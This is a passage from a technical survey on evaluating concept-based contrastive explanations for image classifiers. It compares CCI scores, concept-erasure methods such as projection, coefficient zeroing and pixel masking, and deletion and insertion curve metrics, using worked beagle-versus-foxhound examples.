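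With a zero baseline, a missing feature can never count as evidence. If an image contains none of concept i, then u_i equals the baseline and CCI_i is zero, whatever the classifier has learned about that concept. Yet people often explain a contrast by something missing, such as the strokes that a handwritten "3" lacks compared with an "8". Using the average coefficients of foxhounds as the baseline would give absent features a nonzero score, but it would also change the question from why the image favours beagle to why it favours beagle more than a typical foxhound does.

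Visser and colleagues describe the class pair as a whole with two averages over a set of images, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. A concept that scores +2 on half the images and −2 on the other half has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 2. This cannot happen with NMF coefficients and a linear head, because a concept's score then has the same sign on every image that contains it, so the absolute average adds no information.

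Both averages combine how often a concept appears with how much it matters when it does. A concept that scores 5 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on all of them. Fel and colleagues separated the two for single classes by counting how often each concept was the most important one in an image. For "lemon", the texture of the peel came first in 90% of images. The same count for CCI would show whether the top-ranked concept is typical of the pair or ranks first because of a few unusual photographs.

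The deletion test uses the concepts sorted by signed average, from highest to lowest. Deletion can start from the top, with the strongest evidence for beagle, or from the bottom, with the strongest evidence for foxhound.

### Splitting the score between the two logits

A single CCI score does not show how a concept affects each class. Since the margin is a difference between two logits, and Integrated Gradients treats sums term by term, the score splits exactly into two parts:

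CCI_i = P_i + Q_i.

P_i is the concept's effect on the target's logit. Q_i is its effect on the foil's logit with the sign reversed, so Q_i is positive when the concept lowers the foil's logit. The table applies these definitions to the three concepts of the invented example and adds a fourth, a white tail tip, which affects only the beagle logit.

| Concept | P (beagle) | Q (foxhound, sign reversed) | CCI | Kind of evidence |
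|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping ears | +5 | −5 | 0 | Shared, cancels out |
| Coat pattern | +2 | −4 | −2 | Shared, stronger for foxhound |
| White tail tip | +2 | 0 | +2 | One-sided |
| Muzzle shape | +1 | +2 | +3 | Directly contrastive |

The ears and a concept that the classifier ignores both have a CCI of zero, but the split distinguishes them because the ears strongly affect both logits. It also shows which scores are sensitive to reconstruction errors. If rebuilding the activation shrinks the ears' effect on the foxhound logit by 10%, from 5 to 4.5, their CCI changes from 0 to +0.5, and they appear to be weak evidence for beagle. The same percentage error in the muzzle's effect on foxhound would change its score by only 0.2. Visser and colleagues found large shared effects of this kind for beagle and foxhound, so reconstruction errors may distort scores most for the pairs that people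 most want explained.

The labels in the last column are less reliable than the CCI scores. If a second classifier were identical except that the muzzle added an extra 2 to every logit, its probabilities would be the same. But the muzzle's effect would now be +3 on beagle and 0 on foxhound, so its label would change from directly contrastive to one-sided, even though its CCI would still be +3. One way to remove this ambiguity is to subtract the average of all 1,000 logits from each logit before computing P and Q. The two parts then measure how much a concept raises or lowers each class relative to the average class.

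### Comparing an image with its nearest counterpart

Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, ask why a photograph shows a teapot rather than a vase, but they don't use a margin. They retrained VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, to separate only these two classes. For each correctly classified photograph, their method compares activations to find the most similar photograph from the other class. It treats each of the 512 channels in one layer as a concept and scores it with Concept Relevance Propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through the network to measure how much each channel contributed. It then discards the concepts that appear in both images and lists those found only in the teapot image, followed by those found only in the vase image.

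This method's explanations can therefore include a missing feature, such as a spout, unlike those from CCI with a zero baseline. But the method discards shared concepts even when they affect the two classes differently. In the invented example, a beagle and a foxhound both have the coat pattern, so the method would drop it, although the pattern moves the margin by −2. The explanation also depends on which single image is nearest.

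Kaidashova and colleagues used the length of their explanations as a measure of simplicity. They sorted the concepts by relevance and divided them into four groups, each accounting for a quarter of the total relevance. Explanations built from the strongest group had a median of about 17 concepts, while those from the weakest had about 100. They conclude that highly relevant concepts give shorter explanations, but this follows largely from how they formed the groups, since it takes many more weak concepts to make up a quarter of the total. They also checked whether altering the image changed the length. In their results section they report that added noise made explanations shorter, but in their discussion they say it made them longer.

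Neither test measures faithfulness. A deletion test for this method would switch off the listed channels in order of relevance and record the margin between teapot and vase after each step.

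## How to remove or restore a concept

To turn a ranked list of concepts into a curve, a researcher needs a way to remove each concept. Kumar and Ahuja list six deletion tests from five concept-based methods. Four of the tests edit the photograph, one edits the network's weights, and one edits the concept coefficients. The choice matters because two edits aimed at the same concept can move the margin by very different amounts, and sometimes neither removes only that concept.

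### Setting coefficients to zero

C-Deletion works in concept space. If S is the set of concepts whose coefficients the researcher sets to zero, the rebuilt activation is

g′ = Σ u_i w_i, summed over the concepts i not in S,

where w_i is the CAV of concept i. C-Insertion uses the same formula but begins with every concept in S, so its first point is an activation made entirely of zeros.

This edit changes the same quantities that the CCI scores describe. Zero is also a natural value for an NMF coefficient, since an image without grass should have a grass coefficient of zero. The coefficients and CAVs have no negative entries, so g′ has none either, like the activations to which NMF applies.

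The drawback is that the rebuilding error enters every point on the curve, including the first, where the researcher hasn't deleted anything yet. As before, δ is the rebuilding error in the activation g, and d is short for θ_a − θ_b. One unit of concept i then adds m_i = d · w_i to the margin. For a linear head,

M(g′) = M(g) + d · δ − Σ u_i m_i, summed over the concepts i in S.

The term d · δ is the same at every step. In the earlier example of a foxhound feature missing from the beagle basis, it equals 4, so the curve would start at 3 instead of −1 and stay 4 too high. The differences between steps would still be right, but the count of deletions needed to reverse the classifier's preference would be wrong. With a nonlinear head, the error can also change the shape of the curve.

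In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) used SPLiCE, a method that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few concepts and rebuilds it without the unwanted one. On VGG19 networks, the rebuilding often changed the prediction before they had erased any concept, so they stopped using SPLiCE there. The rebuilding error also depends on the image. Kumar and Ahuja point out that CAVs found on one class's images rebuild another class's images badly. CAVs found on beagle photographs will therefore probably distort the curves for foxhounds more than those for beagles.

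A simple change avoids the error when the original activation is available. Instead of rebuilding, the researcher subtracts only the unwanted concepts' contributions from the original:

g′ = g − Σ u_i w_i, summed over the concepts i in S.

The first point of the curve is then the classifier's true margin, and with a linear head, each deletion changes the margin by exactly as much as it does in concept space. This keeps the remainder of g that the basis cannot represent, but the remainder contains no more of the deleted concept, at least along its CAV. With non-negative least squares, the remainder's dot product with each CAV is zero if the concept's coefficient is positive, and zero or negative otherwise. The drawback is that g′ may have negative entries wherever the basis overestimates the activation.

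### Projecting out a direction

Visser and colleagues also edit the original activation, but they remove more than u_i w_i. They subtract the activation's whole projection on the CAV:

g′ = g − (g · ŵ_i) ŵ_i,

where ŵ_i is the CAV scaled to length 1. After this edit, g′ is at right angles to the CAV. The formula doesn't use the concept coefficients at all, so it works for any direction, including one that a user found from example pictures.

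To remove several concepts, they subtract the projection on the span of the CAVs, meaning the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. If W_S is the matrix with the selected CAVs as its columns and the CAVs are linearly independent, this is

g′ = g − W_S (W_Sᵀ W_S)⁻¹ W_Sᵀ g.

The span of the CAVs is necessary because subtracting the individual projections of overlapping CAVs would remove the shared part twice. Removing them one after another also fails, because the second subtraction can make the activation's component along the first direction negative. With the span, the result doesn't depend on the order of removal.

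For insertion, the researcher can start with the span of all ten CAVs removed and put concepts back by shrinking the set S. Unlike C-Insertion, which starts empty, this method starts with the other 2,038 directions untouched, so the margin can be far from zero at the start.

### How overlap changes the result

Projection removes exactly one concept if the CAVs are at right angles to one another. NMF does not require that, and an invented example shows what can go wrong. Take two CAVs of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 between them. An image has coefficients of 2 and 3, and one unit of the concepts adds +1 and −0.5 to the margin respectively. The margin is

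2 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

Setting the first coefficient to zero leaves 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. The margin falls by 2, as the first concept's CCI score predicts.

Projecting out the first CAV gives a different answer. The activation's dot product with that CAV is 2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8, because each unit of the second concept also points 0.6 units in the first direction. The projection therefore subtracts 3.8 units, although the first concept supplied only 2. The coefficients become −1.8 and 3, and the margin falls by 3.8 instead of 2, to −1.8 − 1.5 = −3.3. The extra 1.8 comes from removing part of the second concept.

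With NMF, this error always makes projection remove too much of the concept's direction, because the vectors have no negative entries and so the cosine between any two of them is never negative. If ten CAVs all had coefficients of 1 and cosines of 0.3 with one another, projecting out one of them would remove 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 units, although the concept supplied only 1. Projecting out a concept whose coefficient is zero can also change the margin, because its CAV overlaps with those of concepts the image does contain.

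Overlap also makes a concept's effect depend on when it is removed or restored. In the example, deleting the first concept by projection while the second is present lowers the margin by 3.8. Restoring the first concept after both directions have been removed, so that only the second CAV is projected out, raises the margin from 0 to 2.6. In concept space, each of these steps changes the margin by 2. Insertion and deletion curves drawn by projection can therefore give different sizes for the same concept's effect even when the head is linear.

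Visser and colleagues do not report the cosines between their CAVs, so a reader can't tell how far their activation-space results differ from the results of deleting the concepts alone. A ten-by-ten table of cosines would be enough to judge this.

### Holding the other concepts fixed

To avoid such side effects, Canizales and colleagues require erasure to reduce the strength of the erased concept to zero and leave the strength of every other concept unchanged. Their concepts are words, such as "harbour" or "wheels". They get a vector for each word from CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space, and use a linear map to move the classifier's activations into that space and back.

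Among all the activations that meet the condition, their procedure picks the one closest to the original. With all the concept vectors as the columns of W, the formula is

g′ = g − W (WᵀW)⁺ (Wᵀg − t),

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which also works when some vectors are redundant. The vector t lists the desired dot products: zero for an erased concept and the original value for each of the others. If the vectors are at right angles and have length 1, the formula reduces to ordinary projection.

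The definition measures a concept's strength by the cosine between the activation and the concept vector, while the formula fixes their dot product. Neither is the concept coefficient, and the difference is large when concepts overlap. In the example, the second CAV's dot product with the activation is 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2. Keeping it at 4.2 after removing the direction that the two concepts share requires raising the second concept's coefficient from 3 to 6.56.

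| Edit aimed at the first concept | Coefficients | Dot products with the two CAVs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 | 3.8, 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Set its coefficient to zero | 0, 3 | 1.8, 3 | −1.5 |
| Project out its CAV | −1.8, 3 | 0, 1.92 | −3.3 |
| Erase it and fix the other dot product | −3.94, 6.56 | 0, 4.2 | −7.22 |

Which edit is correct depends on how we define the amount of a concept in an activation. Only the first edit deletes one concept and leaves the other unchanged if the amount is the coefficient, and only the last does if it is the dot product. Projection fails under both definitions because it makes the first coefficient negative and lowers the second dot product. A deletion test should use the same definition as the score it tests. CCI scores coefficients and predicts a fall of 2, so a fall of 7.72 under the last edit would be little evidence of whether the score was right.

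The three edits agree better when the overlap is small. With a cosine of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the margins would be −1.5, −1.8 and −1.94. With a cosine of 0.95, the last edit would give a margin of about −73. This would be a serious problem for a combined beagle and foxhound basis, which has near-duplicate vectors. Canizales and colleagues reduce the risk by dropping the less common of any two words whose vectors have a cosine above 0.9.

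They also tried the different rules on the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes taken from ImageNet. Besides their own procedure and SPLiCE, they used LEACE, which needs images labelled for the presence of the concept. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect the concept. For each image, they searched for small sets of words whose erasure changes the prediction. The table gives the average number of sets of one or two words they found per image.

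| Images | Fixed dot products | SPLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, classified correctly | 3.5 | 10.4 | 258.6 |
| Trucks, misclassified | 400.9 | 43.1 | 420.9 |

The searches had a time limit of ten hours, so some counts may be incomplete. Even so, a concept that looks decisive under one rule can easily look unimportant under another. The counts also include changes to any other class, rather than only to a fixed foil.

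### Removing only the excess over a baseline

The edits so far take a concept down to zero by one measure or another. In Visual-TCAV, De Santis and colleagues instead take it down to the level found in random images. They edit the last convolutional layer, before the network averages over the image, so there is a separate activation F_ij for each position in a grid. Their CAV, p, is the average activation for pictures of the concept minus the average for random pictures. The first step is to measure how far each position points along p:

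α_ij = (F_ij · p) / ‖p‖².

They average this quantity over all positions in the random images to get a baseline, β. They then remove only the excess:

F_ij(t) = F_ij − t × max(0, α_ij − β) p,

with t rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Positions below the baseline don't change. If the layer normally ends in a ReLU, they apply another ReLU after the edit to replace any negative entries with zero.

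The baseline partly corrects for overlap. If the two-concept example describes a single position and β is 1, the edit lowers the dot product with the first CAV from 3.8 to 1, and the margin becomes −2.3. This is closer to the −1.5 from zeroing the coefficient than the −3.3 from using a baseline of 0. The two edits would agree exactly with a baseline of 1.8, because the second concept contributes 1.8 along the first CAV in this image. But β is an average over random images, so it will match the overlap in a particular photograph only by chance.

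Removing a concept in small steps shows how the logit changes along the way, which is useful when later layers are nonlinear. The curve's horizontal axis is then the share of one concept removed, so to test a ranking, the researcher has to draw a curve for each concept and compare them. If two concepts overlap, both curves include the effect of the shared part. De Santis and colleagues similarly do not expect their attributions to add up across concepts.

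Here, insertion at step t produces the same activation as deletion at step 1 − t, so the insertion curve is the deletion curve in reverse and gives no new information. De Santis and colleagues note this and report both curves for completeness.

### Editing the photograph

A researcher can also delete a concept before the image enters the network. With a mask m that is 1 on the pixels that show the concept and 0 elsewhere, the edited image is

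x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ c,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel and c is the replacement. In ACE, according to Kumar and Ahuja, c is a constant grey. In MCD, a method that represents a concept by several directions instead of one, it is inpainting, which fills the hole from the surrounding image.

Unlike the other methods, pixel edits don't rely on the CAV being right, because the whole network processes the edited image from the first layer. If a ranking passes in concept space but fails on edited pixels, the concept vectors may not correspond to the features that people see in the example crops. Anyone can also look at the edited photographs and check that a concept, such as ears, is gone.

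However, the replacement can introduce evidence of its own. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues note in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that many fill colours are not neutral to a network. The outline of the hole can also reveal the object, since a grey patch that exactly covers an ear keeps the ear's shape. Inpainting hides the outline better, but it may restore the feature that the researcher wanted to remove, and the deep generative models that can do inpainting are expensive to train.

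HU-MCD passes the mask through the network along with the image instead of filling in the hidden region. Each layer discards values that depend only on hidden pixels. At the mask's edges, a convolution combines visible and hidden pixels, so some outputs depend on both. Discarding all of these outputs shrinks the visible region quickly, while keeping them reveals part of what the mask should hide. An earlier version of the scheme padded the edge with the average of nearby visible pixels, but this could turn a closely cropped tyre into a uniform patch with no recognisable shape.

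Grobrügge and colleagues compromise by applying the mask only after the first convolutional layer. In a ResNet50, that layer combines blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, so the network also receives information from a narrow band around each visible segment. They also shrink any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image, so that a visible background doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front of it. They call this approach pragmatic but not flawless, which seems fair.

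None of these replacements can separate two concepts that occupy the same pixels. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a golf ball's dimples and round shape. Similarly, a beagle's coat pattern covers most of its body, so masking the coat also removes the evidence of the dog's build. This is a serious limitation for closely related breeds, which may differ mostly in shape and colouring.

### Zeroing weights

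CDISCO, which finds its concepts with a matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition, has one test that greys out pixels and another that edits the network. In the second, as Kumar and Ahuja describe it, the researchers set the parameters associated with a concept to zero and measure the accuracy for the class. If K_i is the set of activation entries associated with concept i, the version of this edit for a linear head is

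z′_k = b_k + Σ θ_km g_m, summed over the entries m not in K_i,

where b_k is the constant term for class k and θ_km is its weight on entry m.

Zeroing these weights has the same effect on the logits as zeroing the corresponding entries of the activation. Editing the weights is more convenient because one edit applies to all images and needs no coefficients. But concepts usually share entries. In the two-concept example, let the CAVs be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Zeroing the weights on the first entry deletes the first concept and part of the second, leaving a margin of −3.3, the same as with projection. The second concept uses both entries, so deleting it this way removes everything and leaves a margin of 0, whereas setting its coefficient to zero would leave a margin of 2.

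Removing a concept by deleting weights produces a different classifier, so the test may not explain the original one. If the edit is in an early layer, the later layers will also receive inputs that they never had in training.

### Does the edit delete exactly one concept?

Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections to deletion tests, so they use a different kind of measure, SURF. The first objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept. A replacement value would have to remove the concept completely and leave all the others unchanged, and research on pixel attributions has found that the usual replacement values do not guarantee this.

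Coefficient zeroing isolates a concept best, at least for NMF, because within the basis it removes all of one concept and none of the others. But this is true by construction, and it doesn't show that the network has lost the visual feature, which the basis may have split between two vectors. Projection removes the whole direction but also damages overlapping concepts, while Visual-TCAV leaves a typical amount of the concept behind by design. Masking removes the concept completely at a location, along with everything else there.

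Researchers can measure whether a feature has been removed. Canizales and colleagues trained separate linear detectors on images with and without a concept, aiming for a score of 1 when it was present and 0 when it was absent. In one check on the ResNet18, the horn detector gave 0.65 after they had moved the activations into CLIP's space and back without erasing anything. Erasing "horns" on the way lowered the score to 0.42, while erasing "wings" lowered it only to 0.61, so the erasure was fairly specific but far from complete. They count this as a success because their check requires only that the score fall. The score probably stayed well above 0 because the text vector for "horns" differs from the direction that detects horns in photographs, so removing one leaves much of the other.

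Kumar and Ahuja mention marginalisation as a more accurate alternative, in which the researcher averages the output over the feature's plausible values instead of choosing one replacement. They object that this usually requires heavy computation in many dimensions. With a linear head it requires much less, because the average margin over many values of u_i equals the margin at the average value. The researcher only needs to replace u_i with its mean, or with a prediction from the other coefficients. Deleting the ear concept would then mean setting it to the expected amount of ear rather than to no ears, and the CCI baseline would have to change accordingly.

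### Activations that no image produces

The second objection is that an edited activation may be unlike any the network produces in practice. A highly nonlinear model can behave unpredictably on such activations, so its output may reveal little about how it processes real images. Kumar and Ahuja cite researchers who altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. Kumar and Ahuja also argue that edits to concepts and weights have the same problem as edits to pixels.

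Projection with NMF vectors almost guarantees an unrealistic activation. After the edit, the dot product of g′ with the CAV is zero. Because the CAV has no negative entries, g′ must have at least one negative entry unless it is zero wherever the CAV is positive. In the example with CAVs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation is (3.8, 2.4), and projecting out the second CAV gives (1.28, −0.96). If the layer ends in a ReLU, no image can produce the negative entry. Replacing −0.96 with zero makes the activation look more normal but brings part of the second concept back. Coefficient zeroing avoids negative entries, but it can still produce unrealistic combinations, such as a beagle with no head.

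How much unrealistic activations matter depends mainly on the head. With a linear head, like the one in Visser and colleagues' test, one unit of a concept changes the margin by the same amount whether or not the activation is realistic, so the unpredictable behaviour that Kumar and Ahuja describe cannot occur in the part of the network that processes the edit. Their objection is much stronger for cuts at earlier layers and for edited photographs. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations*, for example, erasing "wheels" raised the wheel detector's score from 0.93 to 10.6 with one method of mapping activations back from CLIP's space. Canizales and colleagues attribute such results to erased activations being slightly outside the normal distribution, and they chose another mapping that handled them better.

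Some departure from real images is unavoidable. If every beagle photograph shows both ears and a muzzle, only artificial activations can separate their effects. Comparison with a random ranking helps a little, because it uses the same kind of edit. But it doesn't remove the problem, because deleting a concept with a large coefficient moves the activation farther than deleting one that is barely present.

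The distance from an edited activation to the nearest real one usually grows as more concepts are deleted, so the early part of a deletion curve is more trustworthy than the rest, as is the late part of a C-Insertion curve. For a nonlinear head, it would be useful to plot this distance underneath the curve. If the margin changes abruptly where the distance becomes large, the change may come from the edit rather than the concept.

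## Drawing the curves and summarising them

Once a researcher has chosen how to remove a concept, drawing the curves takes little computation. The encoder runs only once per image, to give the concept coefficients, and only the head runs again after each edit. For r concepts in a fixed order, the procedure in concept space is:

1. Rebuild the activation from all the coefficients and record the margin. This is the first point of the deletion curve.
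2. Set the first concept's coefficient to zero, rebuild the activation, pass it through the head and record the margin. Leave that coefficient at zero and do the same with the second concept, and so on until every coefficient is zero.
3. For the insertion curve, start with every coefficient at zero and record the margin. Then restore the concepts one at a time, in the chosen order, recording the margin after each.
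4. Average the margins at each step over the images of a class pair, and then over the pairs.

Each curve has r + 1 points. For an order π, D_π(k) is the margin after deleting the first k concepts, and I_π(k) is the margin after inserting the first k. Projection uses the same loop with a different edit.

### One photograph with four concepts

Suppose a photograph of a beagle contains four concepts with additive effects. The classifier head has no constant term, so both logits are zero when all the coefficients are zero.

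| Concept | Adds to beagle logit | Adds to foxhound logit | Adds to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Coat | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Muzzle | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Tail | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

The next table gives the margin after each deletion for five orders. CCI+ first deletes the concept with the most positive contrastive score, and CCI− the one with the most negative.

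| Order | Sequence | Start | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | 4 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCI+ | muzzle, ears, tail, coat | 1.8 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| CCI− | coat, tail, ears, muzzle | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Beagle logit | ears, muzzle, coat, tail | 1.8 | 1.3 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Size of CCI | muzzle, coat, ears, tail | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Random | average of all 24 orders | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

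Every curve starts at 1.8 and ends at 0, so the curves for different orders can differ only between those endpoints. If the head had constant terms, the curves would end at the difference between the two classes' constants instead.

### Why the curves turn

All four concepts add to the beagle logit, so its deletion curve can only fall, whatever order they are deleted in. The margin can rise as well as fall, because deleting the coat removes more evidence for foxhound than for beagle.

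Under CCI+, the margin falls as long as the deleted concepts favour beagle. It reaches its lowest point, −1.5, when only the coat is left, and deleting the coat brings it back up to 0. Under CCI−, the margin instead rises to 3.3 and then falls. Visser and colleagues expect such turning points and interpret them as the places where the deletions switch from removing evidence for one class to removing evidence for the other.

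With additive effects, a correct signed order can produce only one such turn, because it deletes all the concepts of one sign before any of the other. The curve for the beagle-logit order turns twice, at −1.2 and 0.3. A second turn in a CCI+ or CCI− curve is therefore worth investigating. It may mean that the ranking is wrong for these images, the concepts interact, or a projection has removed parts of several concepts at once.

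### Choosing the order

Researchers need to state which end of a signed ranking they delete first. Visser and colleagues write that concepts ranked by positive importance "preserve or increase" the margin, presumably meaning while the concepts are present, since deleting them should lower the margin.

Ranking concepts by absolute score suits the claim that certain concepts matter most in either direction. A running margin tests this claim badly because opposite changes cancel. In the example, deleting the muzzle lowers the margin by 2.5 and then deleting the coat raises it by 1.5, so it ends only 1.0 below its start. It would be better to delete each concept separately from the intact image and compare the size of the change in margin with the size of the score.

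The class-wise order, here the order of contributions to the beagle logit, tests whether a contrastive ranking adds anything to an ordinary one. For a fair comparison, the two rankings should differ only in the output they explain. Visser and colleagues use CRAFT's importance, which is computed from Sobol indices, for the class-wise ranking and Integrated Gradients for the contrastive one, so any difference between their two curves may come partly from the scoring method. Ranking by P, the part of CCI that describes the target's logit, would remove this ambiguity without extra computation.

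Random-order curves need to be averaged over many draws. In the example, the margin after two deletions ranges from −1.2 to 3.0, depending on which two concepts are deleted, so a single random order could match either CCI curve by luck. With ten concepts, a researcher can get the exact random average without sampling by computing the margin for every subset. There are 45 possible pairs after two deletions and 1,024 subsets in all. With 25 concepts there are about 34 million subsets, so sampling makes more sense.

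Some concepts may not belong in the ranking. *FaCT* (2025) proposes a measure of concept importance and compares it with gradients and Sobol indices. It found that a few concepts in early layers were always active. Deleting such a concept could damage the output for every image, so a curve may depend heavily on where a ranking places it. The researchers repeated the deletion test without deleting these concepts, and their measure still gave the sharper drop.

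### One ranking per image or per class

A class ranking is based on scores averaged over many images, so it can be wrong for any one of them. In a second photograph, the muzzle is hidden and the ears add 1.5 to the margin instead of 0.5, while the coat and tail contribute as before, giving a margin of 0.3. Averaged over the two photographs, the scores are 1.25 for the muzzle, 1.0 for the ears, 0.3 for the tail and −1.5 for the coat, so CCI+ still deletes the muzzle first. This leaves the second photograph's margin at 0.3. A ranking made for that photograph would delete the ears first and lower the margin to −1.2.

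Absent concepts are common with NMF. Fel and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.44 for a ResNet50. This must be the share of coefficients that are zero, because k-means, which uses one concept per image, scores 0.95, but they describe it as the share that are nonzero. With ten concepts, about four would be absent from a typical image, and deleting them would leave flat steps in its curve.

Averaged over the two photographs, the margin after one deletion is −0.2 with the class ranking and −0.95 with separate rankings. The two kinds of ranking suit different claims, so the lower value does not make separate rankings the better explanation. A test of how the classifier distinguishes beagles from foxhounds in general should use the same ranking for every photograph. Bhusal and colleagues do this by computing one set of Sobol indices for a whole class. Separate rankings suit claims about why the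 classifier labelled a particular photograph as it did.

### Insertion is deletion read backwards

Inserting concepts in one order gives the same curve as deleting them in the reverse order, read from right to left, provided both use the same baseline. The proof takes only a few lines. After k insertions in the order π, the concepts present are π(1) to π(k), and all the others are at the baseline. Now delete in the reverse order, starting with π(r). After r − k deletions, the concepts π(r) back to π(k + 1) are at the baseline, and π(1) to π(k) are present. The two activations are identical, so they have the same margin:

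I_π(k) = D_rev(π)(r − k).

The argument doesn't use linearity, so it holds for any head. It also holds for projection if insertion starts with the span of all the CAVs removed, since each point depends only on which CAVs the researcher has projected out.

In the example, inserting in the CCI+ order gives margins of 0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.3 and 1.8, which are the margins of the CCI− deletion curve read from last to first. Deleting from both ends of a ranking therefore also measures both insertion curves. Visser and colleagues use both CCI+ and CCI−, so insertion would give them no new information.

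If effects are additive, even the second deletion curve is redundant. When deletion and insertion follow the same order, they have changed the same concepts after k steps, so their margins always add up to the starting margin plus the final one. In the example, the CCI+ deletion and insertion margins add up to 1.8 at every step. After one step, they are −0.7 and 2.5.

Insertion and deletion in the same order give different information when concepts interact. Suppose the ears and the muzzle can replace each other, so that the margin is 2 if either is present and 0 if both are missing. Deleting the ears and then the muzzle gives margins of 2, 2 and 0, so the ears appear to have no effect. Inserting them in the same order gives 0, 2 and 2, so the ears appear to account for the whole margin. A researcher who saw only one curve would misjudge how much the decision depends on the ears.

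Pixel tests usually violate the identity's requirement that deletion and insertion use the same baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, replace deleted pixels with zeros but start insertion from a blurred image. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce heatmaps that maximise insertion area. They derive the same identity for pixels and note this requirement. C-Deletion and C-Insertion both use zero coefficients, so the identity applies to them exactly.

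Descriptions of the insertion and deletion order are unreliable. Fel and colleagues add the highest-scoring concept first in their appendix, which confirms that "increasing order" in their main text is a slip. Møller and colleagues also describe insertion in order of "increasing importance", but their formula inserts the most important features first. Their deletion formula removes the least important features first, although the accompanying text says to remove the most important first. A researcher who followed either paper's text literally would draw a different curve, so a report of a test should name the first concept deleted or inserted in at least one example.

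### What to plot on the vertical axis

Which ranking scores better can depend on the output measured. The first deletion in the beagle-logit order lowers the beagle logit from 7.5 to 3.5, while the first in the CCI+ order lowers it only to 5.5. CCI+ would therefore wrongly score worse on a test of the beagle logit, even though it lowers the margin faster.

A probability has a similar problem with direction. If beagle and foxhound were the only classes, the probability of beagle would be

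p = 1 / (1 + exp(−M)),

which is 0.86 for a margin of 1.8. Deleting the coat raises the margin by 1.5 and the probability by 0.11, to 0.96. A fall of 1.5 in the margin would lower the probability by 0.28, to 0.57. On images that the classifier assigns to the target, a probability curve therefore understates evidence for the foil. Using all 1,000 classes adds the effects of the other 998.

Probabilities are still common in work on single classes. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compares the change in a concept's Visual-TCAV importance with the drop in the class's probability after the concept is removed from images of that class. The rank correlation is 0.656, so larger changes in importance tend to accompany larger drops, but with many exceptions. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve. Some flattening is inevitable because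 a probability can't fall below zero, however good the importance scores are.

Accuracy is easy to understand but discards even more information. Bhusal and colleagues measure the share of images for which the correct class still has the highest logit after each deletion. If beagle and foxhound were the only classes, deleting the muzzle would make a correct prediction wrong, but deleting the coat would leave it correct, so the accuracy curve could not distinguish the coat from a concept with no effect. Accuracy also falls when a third class, such as basset, has a higher logit than both breeds. For class pairs, the share of images on which the margin changes sign is a better measure. Reporting it alongside the margin shows how often the deletions change which of the two classes scores higher.

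*FaCT* plots both the target's logit and accuracy, which guards against a result that depends on only one of them. But of the four outputs discussed here, only the margin measures the size and direction of a two-class effect without interference from other classes, so it should be the main curve.

### Area under the curve

To reduce a curve to a single number, researchers usually take the area under it. With steps of width 1/r, so that the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the trapezoidal rule gives

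A = [½D(0) + D(1) + … + D(r − 1) + ½D(r)] / r.

The area under the curve is its average height. For CCI+ in the example, the deletion area is (0.9 − 0.7 − 1.2 − 1.5 + 0) / 4 = −0.625. The other deletion areas are 2.425 for CCI−, 0.325 for the beagle-logit order and 0.9 for a random order. A good CCI+ ranking should have a low deletion area, and a good CCI− ranking should have a high one. The CCI+ insertion curve is the CCI− deletion curve in reverse, so its area is also 2.425.

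Different curves can have the same area. Ranking by the size of CCI gives the same area as the beagle-logit order, 0.325. After one deletion, the margin is −0.7 under the CCI order and 1.3 under the beagle-logit order. After two, the margins are 0.8 and −1.2. Only the CCI order deletes the most decisive concept first, so it helps to print the curve next to its area.

An area also treats one order as the solution for every number of concepts. Møller and colleagues show that, for insertion, this requires the best set of n features always to lie inside the best set of n + 1. The order with the largest area then gives the best set of every size. Additive effects satisfy this condition, and Fel and colleagues prove a related result for a linear head, which the next section builds on. Interactions between concepts can violate it. Suppose the muzzle alone gives a margin of 2, and the ears and coat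 alone give 0.5 each. The ears and coat together give 3, while the muzzle with either of them gives 2.5. The best single concept is the muzzle, but the best pair leaves it out, so no order can be best at both sizes.

Published areas follow different conventions and are hard to compare. For deletion, Bhusal and colleagues use the area over the accuracy curve, so higher is better:

C-Del = [sum over k from 1 to r of (Accuracy₀ − Accuracy_k)] / (r + 1).

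Dividing by r + 1 keeps the deletion score below 1. Even if accuracy fell from 100% to zero at the first deletion, the score would be 0.83 with five concepts and 0.96 with 25. The insertion score uses the trapezoidal rule, so a jump from zero to 100% at the first insertion would give 0.90 with five concepts and 0.98 with 25. Part of the reported rise in scores between 5 and 25 concepts may therefore come from these formulas rather than from better concepts.

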